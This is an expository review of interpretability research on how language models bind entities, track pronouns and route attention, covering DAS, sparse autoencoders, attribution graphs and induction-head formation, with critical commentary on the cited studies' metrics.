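With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism predicted most of Gemma 2 2B's answers when the inserted state pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20 percent when it pointed to the middle of the list. In the middle, the reflexive mechanism had more influence when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism when it came last, and both when it came in between. The other models showed a similar pattern.

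The 20 percent figure counts only exact matches. Some of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions, but most of these came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism predicted. Information about position is therefore imprecise in the middle of a list, but not absent.

The blurring depends mainly on the number of groups. It increased as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, and padding the shorter lists to the length of the longest changed it little. This helps explain why earlier work on binding IDs and lookbacks could account for models' answers by order alone. Those studies used lists of two or three groups, which have few or no middle positions.

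Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reached a similar result without deciding in advance where to look. They used lists of ten groups and sorted the inputs by whether the positional hypothesis correctly predicted what happened when they swapped states between inputs. The hypothesis worked mainly for questions about the first three groups and the last one, and failed mainly for the six in between.

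### A formula for the mixture

To find out how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that gives each group $i$ in a list of $n$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the example with Ann, they are 2, 1 and 3. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also receive some of the score. Its width is

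$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

which allows the curve to be wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group, because $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The researchers fitted the weights and the curve to Gemma 2 2B's answers on the music task. They ran 150 patching trials for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three pointers in a 20-group list, and kept 15 percent of the combinations for the final test. They measured the match by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical probability distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

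| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

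The full formula averages 0.95, which the researchers report as 95 percent agreement. The target for each combination was an average over many trials and included only the items in the list, so this figure does not mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers.

The researchers compare this with an average of 0.44 for the older view that models retrieve by position alone. However, their version of that view puts all its weight on one exact position. A curve that also gives weight to nearby positions averages 0.76 without the other two mechanisms, so 0.76 is a fairer baseline. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same curve alone scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on this task, which suggests that this model relies more on position.

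The weights also describe an artificial conflict, since all three mechanisms point to the same group in ordinary text. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same group as one of the others, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose that group. The formula shows which mechanism determines the choice when they disagree, but not how much the model needs each one when they agree.

### Longer and more varied text

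The researchers then inserted filler between the groups, such as "this is a known fact", up to about 10,000 tokens in total. On the box task, Gemma 2 2B's behaviour changed little even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one gained some influence but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, there was almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

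This may help explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts. But the filler sentences deliberately contained nothing to track, so the test is easier than a real document of that length. Changing the wording, for example to say that an object "ended up in" a box, made no clear difference.

The prompt can also affect how much blurring occurs. Tang and colleagues saw a similar blurring across boxes mentioned near each other when a text described removing an object from one of them, but it largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

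### Keeping track of someone's pronoun

Rival mechanisms can also lead to mistakes in ordinary sentences. One example is "The technician hoped they would finish early. The customer was cheerful because she had slept well. The technician said … had completed the repair." The missing pronoun should be "they", which the text has already used for the technician. A model that repeats the latest pronoun will choose "she", and one that relies on a stereotype of technicians may choose "he".

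Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, called this task pronoun fidelity and tested 37 versions of language models on it. Adding one sentence that referred to another person with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Two people who did the task each scored 99.8 percent.

Models that read only from left to right, like the others in this section, got steadily worse as the researchers added more such sentences. With five, Llama-2 70B chose the right pronoun 37 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four pronouns. A growing share of the errors it and similar models made were repeats of the other person's pronoun.

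In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal causes of pronoun errors in ten newer models, mostly from 2024. One distracting sentence lowered these models' accuracy by 8 to 42 percentage points. Llama-3.1 70B fell from 90.4 to 48.8 percent, and Qwen2.5 72B from 93.2 to 82.0. They did not test reasoning models, whose mistakes follow different patterns.

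They proposed three mechanisms:

- **Group binding** retrieves the technician together with the pronoun in the text, "they".
- **Recency** repeats the latest pronoun, "she".
- **Stereotype** uses the pronoun that the model would choose for a technician without any context, here "he".

The texts always introduce the right pronoun first, so a model could also succeed by repeating the first pronoun. Gautam and colleagues warned about this shortcut in their dataset. The search for group binding described below can't rule it out.

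### Searching for the directions that carry a mechanism

Trinley and colleagues looked for these mechanisms with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS is designed to find a piece of information that a network may spread over many neurons.

A tiny network from that paper shows how this can happen. It has to output "true" only if both of its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1. Its two neurons don't store the inputs separately but mix them by rotating them through 20 degrees:

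$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher wants to change the first input from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 1. Copying $h_1$ from a run with inputs (1, 1) into a run with inputs (0, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates both states back by 20 degrees, each input has its own coordinate. Copying the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

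In a language model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. With $R$ as the rotation and $P$ as a matrix that keeps only the first $k$ coordinates, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{original}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{second}}\big]$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the model's output after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction as often as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Trinley and colleagues used a version of this method from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

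Changing the output with a learned direction is weaker evidence than changing it by swapping a whole state, because the direction was optimised to have that effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. In one small Qwen model, it had three times the effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they used a training objective that didn't reward ever larger effects. Trinley and colleagues used the kind of objective that produces such excesses.

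Transformations more flexible than a rotation would make the problem worse. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), unrestricted transformations can match almost any algorithm to any network, and its experiments achieved near-perfect scores even in networks with random weights.

### Two separable parts instead of three

Trinley and colleagues ran the search on six of the models and found directions for all three mechanisms. At the best layer, interchange intervention accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for group binding, from 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and from 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. No mechanism was the strongest in every model.

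They couldn't separate the mechanisms as cleanly as the example with Ann does, because with only three pronouns they had to use second texts in which two of the mechanisms predict the same pronoun. They built three datasets, each with a different pair of mechanisms agreeing, and tested whether directions learned for one mechanism also worked on the datasets for the others.

Recency was distinct from group binding and stereotype. In Gemma 2 9B, the recency directions scored 0.99 on one dataset and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The group binding and stereotype directions mostly scored high or low on the same datasets, and the researchers conclude that they behave like one overlapping set. The paper's summary describes three separable subspaces, but this test supports only two.

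The behavior the researchers call a stereotype also varies by model. Without context, OLMo-2 1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist, so its "stereotype" is a general preference for "he".

### How much the pronoun formula explains

The researchers then fitted a formula like the one for lists. If group binding predicts pronoun $g$, recency $r$ and stereotype $s$, the score of each pronoun $a$ is

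$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

They fitted it to the models' output after swapping whole states, without the learned rotations, so a good fit doesn't confirm the directions that DAS found. The table shows the similarity for five of the ten models.

| Model | All three | Without binding | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
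|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

Across the ten models, the full formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995. The researchers describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5 percent of the models' behaviour, but the score measures similarity between distributions, not the share of correct predictions.

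High scores are also easy to reach with only three pronouns. If a model gives one pronoun 90 percent probability and the others 5 percent each, a formula that always predicts one third for each would still score about 0.73. In OLMo-2 1B, where the stereotype is always "he", the stereotype-only version should predict the same probabilities for every text, yet it scored 0.991.

Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype matter most and that group binding adds little or even introduces noise. The claim about group binding is doubtful. The full formula can ignore group binding by setting its weight to zero, so it should never fit worse than the version without it. In OLMo-2 13B it fits worse by 0.022, which suggests a problem with the fitting or chance differences between the data used for fitting and testing. Many of the other differences in the table are no larger than this.

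### Two routes for copying a pronoun

Finally, Trinley and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved. They distinguished a concept-level route, which copies the pronoun that belongs with the technician, from a token-level route, which repeats a recent word. They expected group binding and stereotype to share the concept-level route, which would explain why the directions for the two overlap.

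To find heads for the concept-level route, they swapped head outputs between texts that introduce the technician first and texts that introduce the customer first. They then removed the highest-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero in new texts. Removing 11 heads from OLMo-2 1B lowered its accuracy from 94 to 16 percent, and removing 29 from Qwen2.5 7B lowered it from 88 to 30 percent. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, removing the chosen heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

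These heads clearly matter, but the swap doesn't establish that they copy the technician's pronoun. A head that always copied it would have much the same output in both orders, so swapping that output would change little. The swap would have a larger effect for heads that copy whichever pronoun comes first.

The token-level route was harder to locate. In OLMo-2 1B, the researchers had to remove 72 heads to lower accuracy from 80 to 44 percent, and removing heads at random also lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent. They take this as evidence that the routes compete and that the head had favoured the wrong, more recent pronoun. But in their example text, the most recent pronoun is the right one. If the other texts follow the same pattern, the gain must have another explanation.

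### Whether the categories match the model

Neither formula alone can show that a model has three mechanisms. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which developed this way of combining hypotheses, notes that an account with no internal structure is trivially faithful. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence for an account that could easily have failed.

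For lists, there is evidence beyond the fit. In Gemma 2 2B, the listed items carried the reflexive signal in layers 6 to 12 and the other two signals in layers 12 to 19. Training can also change how much a model relies on position versus words. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer on lists of up to eight coloured shapes, and the model retrieved answers almost entirely by position. After further training with images, where order doesn't help find the answer, it relied mainly on matching content, even when the task was in text again. Its accuracy on lists longer than any in training rose from 37.2 to 69.5 percent.

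The three signals could all feed into one search. An attention head compares a whole query with a whole key, so matches in position, in name and with a pointer could add up to one score. "Positional", "lexical" and "reflexive" would then describe the information used in the search rather than three separate procedures. The signals also interact in ways the formula leaves out. The lexical signal became stronger when it pointed near the positional signal's target, and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive signal's target.

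The categories researchers use may not match the ones a model uses. Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on artificial data with two known features. The heads split the features into smaller independent parts when they had enough dimensions, and compressed both into shared dimensions when they had too few. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found directions that got a perfect score and seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but these turned out to encode the identities of the two words.

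A middling score may mean that the hypothesis lacks a variable. Li and colleagues trained a model to determine whether "(A and B) or C" is true, and found a location in the network that seemed to encode the answer with an accuracy of 0.78. That location encoded only C, which matches the answer whenever "A and B" is false.

The case for three mechanisms is much weaker for pronouns than for lists. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that a different single mechanism might explain their results just as well, though they expect it to be harder to interpret. A preference for the first pronoun could explain what they attribute to group binding. They could test this by repeating the search for directions with texts that introduce the customer before the technician.

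## Tracing at the level of features and neurons

Experiments like the one with Ann's ale test a specific hypothesis, for example that a state contains a name or a position in a list, so they can miss whatever the researchers didn't think of. Researchers can instead split the model's internal activity into many small parts, look at which texts activate each part, and then trace how the parts affect one another.

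### Why heads and neurons may be the wrong parts

Heads and neurons are parts of a transformer's architecture, and training doesn't require them to match the concepts a model uses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that large components such as heads play many unrelated roles in different texts. One behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and a common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

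A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers at each position. Each autoencoder describes such a vector $x$ with 24,576 features $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

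ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction in the model's vector space, and the autoencoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at once, on average fewer than 130 in these autoencoders. At "Mary" in "John and Mary", one feature might respond to the name and another to any word that follows "and". Researchers or other language models write these descriptions based on texts that activate the feature.

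An autoencoder describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. The weight that directly connects an earlier feature to a transcoder feature is the same for every text, whereas connections through the original MLP vary with the text.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the traced paths. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. But the original model may go through the steps that the cross-layer version skips.

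### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. **Train the transcoder.** They used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.
2. **Put it in place of the MLPs.** The result is the replacement model. Its attention heads are still those of the original and compute as usual.
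3. **Correct it for one prompt.** At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run.
4. **Calculate the connections.** With these values frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms.
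5. **Prune the graph.** An algorithm removes nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. **Group and label the rest.** Researchers combine features that play similar roles on this prompt into "supernodes", mostly by hand.

The replacement model from step 2 is a hard test of the transcoder because errors in early layers affect all later ones. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

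After step 3, the corrected version is guaranteed by construction to give exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Error terms also have no incoming connections, so when an important path leads back to one, the explanation stops there. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

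In step 4, the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two on this prompt. For pruning, the researchers ignore the signs and rescale the connections so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled strengths, the total influence along paths of every length is

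$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

With the usual settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes but reduces the explained share of the behaviour by only 20 percent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, so researchers have to check whether the original model works the same way. They strengthen or suppress features in the original and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

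For one prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph showed two paths to "basketball". The words "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general, while the name promoted basketball. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more and more in the layers after that.

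Their tests of individual graphs are also fairly lenient. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They froze the attention patterns here too, so the tests can't detect an influence that works by changing where a head attends.

### What frozen attention hides

For the store sentence, that influence is most of the mechanism. Suppose a name mover head gives 0.9 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.05 to the first "John". Each name activates a feature with a strength of 2, and the head copies either name with a weight of 3. The connections to the output are then

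$$\text{Mary: } 2 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 5.4, \qquad \text{John: } 2 \times 0.05 \times 3 = 0.3$$

These invented numbers show that the model copied "Mary". But the two connections differ only because of the attention weights, which the researchers took from the original run, so the graph doesn't explain why the head attended to Mary rather than John.

In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads matter because they change these attention weights. An attribution graph would have no connections for that effect, so it would show the last of the four steps that Wang and colleagues traced but not how the first three lead to it.

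Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed an "Aunt Sally" text. Their graph had a strong connection from "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Older methods had already explained this attention pattern in much smaller models. The researchers write that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

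A graph also includes only active features by default. If a model avoids predicting "John" because a feature is inactive, the graph will omit that feature unless researchers already suspect its role and add it.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If the state at each position is a sum of features, an attention score before softmax is a sum over pairs of features, one from the position doing the reading and one from the position being read:

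$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the reading position, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the position being read. We omit the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The largest terms show which combinations of features made the head attend where it did.

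The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph. This is hard with transcoders, because one feature can affect another many layers later through a huge number of chains of heads. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. But the connections through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which makes the results more specific to one prompt.

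For "Aunt Sally", the method found the two stages of induction. At "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the previous word, and heads copied the information that this word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", some heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing only the effect of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" on those heads' attention made the model name other, generic aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

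The previous-token head in earlier studies attends one word back, but this head's attention also depended on the kind of word. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work, so they don't know how much position and the kind of word each contribute.

With "Aunt Mary Sue", two separate matches contributed to the attention on "Sue". "Mary" in the query matched "the word after Mary" in the key, and "an aunt's name" in the query matched "an aunt's name" in the key. The other pairings added little. So one search can add up several kinds of match. The positional, lexical and reflexive signals in lists might combine in the same way, but this example doesn't show that they do.

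The method also helped explain how the model answers a question about whether bananas are yellow. When the researchers changed "yellow" to "red", much the same "banana" features led to the opposite answer, and the original kind of graph couldn't show why. The difference was in which heads carried the information. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another set when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

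A multiple-choice question comes closer to testing binding, because the model has to connect the right year with its letter. The heads that supplied "B" attended to words in that option, where "correct answer" features were active. The researchers couldn't trace those features back much further, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

The sum explains the score for one position, but softmax makes the attention to that position depend on the scores for other positions too. In the store sentence, researchers would have to compare the scores for "Mary" and "John", including the negative terms that reduce attention to "John". Kamath and colleagues can list those terms but still have to search through them by hand. Entity binding and state tracking are among the uses they would most like to try next.

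They also name each head for what it does on the prompt in question and expect it to do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for examining individual heads more closely.

### Different features for the two name orders

Ge and colleagues had already broken attention scores into pairs of features for the store sentence in GPT-2 small. They compared a sentence beginning "When Mary and John" with one beginning "When John and Mary". The answer to both is "Mary".

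The heads agreed fairly well with earlier work. Of the ten that Ge and colleagues name, seven have the same role in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But the features those heads used depended on the order of the names:

| Position | "John and Mary …" | "Mary and John …" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Marked as the second name in a pair joined by "and" | Marked as a person likely to be the main topic |
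| Second "John" | Signals that "and" followed the first "John" | Signals that the first "John" came at the end of such a pair |
| Final "to" | Looks for the name after "and" | Looks for the central person |

This fits the finding by Kissane and colleagues that the position signal mostly records which side of "and" a name was on. The name movers also seem to identify "Mary" by a different property in each name order, whereas in the head-level account they simply attend less to "John".

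The evidence for this is thin because it comes from two sentences. Ge and colleagues call their reading non-rigorous, and GPT-4 supplied the description of the "main topic" feature. They say the two circuits consist of completely different features, but their list includes several features that appear in both, such as those for the words "John" and "Mary". They remove the error terms when they extract a circuit, so the circuit lacks anything the autoencoders failed to capture. Swapping states without the autoencoder over many sentences, as Kissane and colleagues did for "and", could show whether the "main topic" feature matters.

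Other researchers look for the signals between heads in the attention computation itself. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the circuits that GPT-2 uses for this task, identified features that heads use to communicate, and found redundant paths. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed methods for finding the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

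### An audit of wrong answers

Features might also help to explain why a model fails. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the same type and looked for features that were more active when it got the answer wrong. They report an accuracy of 79.7 percent and describe this as within the range of the 2022 study by Wang and colleagues. The two studies measured different things:

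| | Wang and colleagues | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | "Mary" gets a higher score than "John" | "Mary" is the first word the model writes |
| Sentences | 100,000 | 300 |
| Result | 99.3 percent | 79.7 percent |

Continuing "John gave a drink to" with "the" or "his" counts as an error in the audit, even if the model strongly prefers "Mary" to "John". Such words were also serious competitors in the 2022 study. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the model mixed up the two people in a fifth of the sentences.

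Most of the failures involved "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about them, but on only 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't list what the model wrote instead, but it may often have been "the", since "the keys to the …" is a common phrase. Zhang and colleagues, who compared only the two names, also found that the object could affect the answer, but in a small number of sentences.

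The feature most strongly associated with failure had the label "cryptographic keys". Its average activity was 10.28 on failed sentences and 0.18 on successful ones. One could easily conclude that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts its search for the right name. The researchers tested that idea in three ways:

- **Removing the feature.** They removed it from the residual stream before layer 8 at every position. Accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7 to 4.4 percent, when it should have risen.
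- **Predicting failure without features.** A simple classifier that used the raw residual stream predicted failures as well as one that used the 100 best features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.929 and 0.927.
- **Drawing new sentences.** In five random samples, including the original one, the model failed on 75 to 93 percent of the "keys" sentences. The "cryptographic keys" feature came first in only one of the five.

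The word "keys" does have an effect, but the feature probably just detects the word. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged feature activity over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a sentence that ends "gave the keys to". Without the "keys" sentences, the number of features significantly associated with success or failure fell from 146 to 5. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested only one feature at one layer, so a group of features or an earlier layer could still cause the effect.

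### Reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. His essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" argued that most neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active.

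One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that both images contain, though researchers had long taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In a language model, a neuron that responds to "iy" may also respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", and the first and last of these look unrelated unless you see the step between them.

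He also returned to GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he interpreted 1.7 percent of its neurons in 2023 and now judges that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The increase partly reflects a change in the test. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent that people were discussing online was not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that knowing part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture.

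A second Goodfire post measured how many neurons matter at a time. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. The test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. If a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the model's performance on any given text, tracing them individually becomes more practical. The result doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning.

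With readable neurons, researchers could trace the model's own parts and avoid some of the errors that transcoders introduce. They would still have to explain attention, because a neuron works at a single position. For example, explaining why information about "Mary" reached the end of the sentence would require explaining the attention heads that moved it there.

### A shift away from complete explanations

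According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Such a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

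Besides difficulty, Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate harmful behaviour by models and the fact that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

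## Small models trained from scratch

Most of the circuits described so far come from finished models, which reveal little about how the circuits formed. Researchers can study formation more closely by training small models on one artificial task, because they choose all the data and can intervene at any point in training.

### What the right name is worth

Tracking people can lower a model's loss. Suppose a text has mentioned two people, and one of their names comes next. A model that ignores the earlier text might give that name a probability of 1 in 1,000.

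| What the model does (invented numbers) | Probability of the right name | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the earlier text | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Copies either of the two names | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Always chooses the right name | 1 | 0 |

Copying either name reduces the loss by about 6.2 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Choosing the right one reduces it by at most another 0.69 nats. If the text had ten people in it, choosing correctly could reduce the loss by up to 2.3 nats, since that is the loss left by a random choice among ten names.

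The second saving is small, but training still pushes the model towards it when the model gives both names the same probability. At that point, a small increase in the logit difference lowers the loss by half the size of the increase. At a difference of 3.56, the average for GPT-2 small on the store sentences, only 0.03 of the 0.69 nats would remain.

The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrives at the name, so if the first person mentioned is nearly always the right answer in the training data, a model that always picks the first name does almost as well as one that tracks who did what. Following a chain of references lowers the loss further only on texts where such shortcuts fail.

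### Why heads that depend on each other form late

An induction head can't find its match until a previous-token head works, and the previous-token head does little to improve the prediction until another head uses its output. Each head therefore gets little training signal while the other is untrained.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model whose output is a product of three parts. With single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in place of their vectors, and a target of 1, the loss and its slope are

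$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three parts are at 0.1, the slope pushing $a$ upwards is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as steep. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly when the three parts learn together, but if two of them already work, the third improves smoothly from the start.

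To see whether real heads behave this way, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of images and labels. A sequence might show image A with label 3, image B with label 1, and then image A again, where the right answer is 3. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has to read the answer from the context.

Accuracy stayed at about 50 percent for a long time, because the model gave the two labels in the sequence roughly equal probability. Its loss during this period was 0.69, the same as for copying either of two names. Accuracy later rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

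The researchers repeated the training while supplying some of the steps ready-made from the beginning, a method they call clamping.

| Steps supplied from the start | Steps left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All others | Similar |
| Everything in the first layer | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
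| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes from the interaction of three parts: the first layer, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. When they increased the number of possible labels, copying took longer to learn but matching did not. Increasing the number of image classes had the opposite effect. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy.

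Clamping is stronger evidence than a series of training snapshots because it shows how the rest of training changes when one part is already in place, not just that two changes happened together.

### How training gets past the plateau

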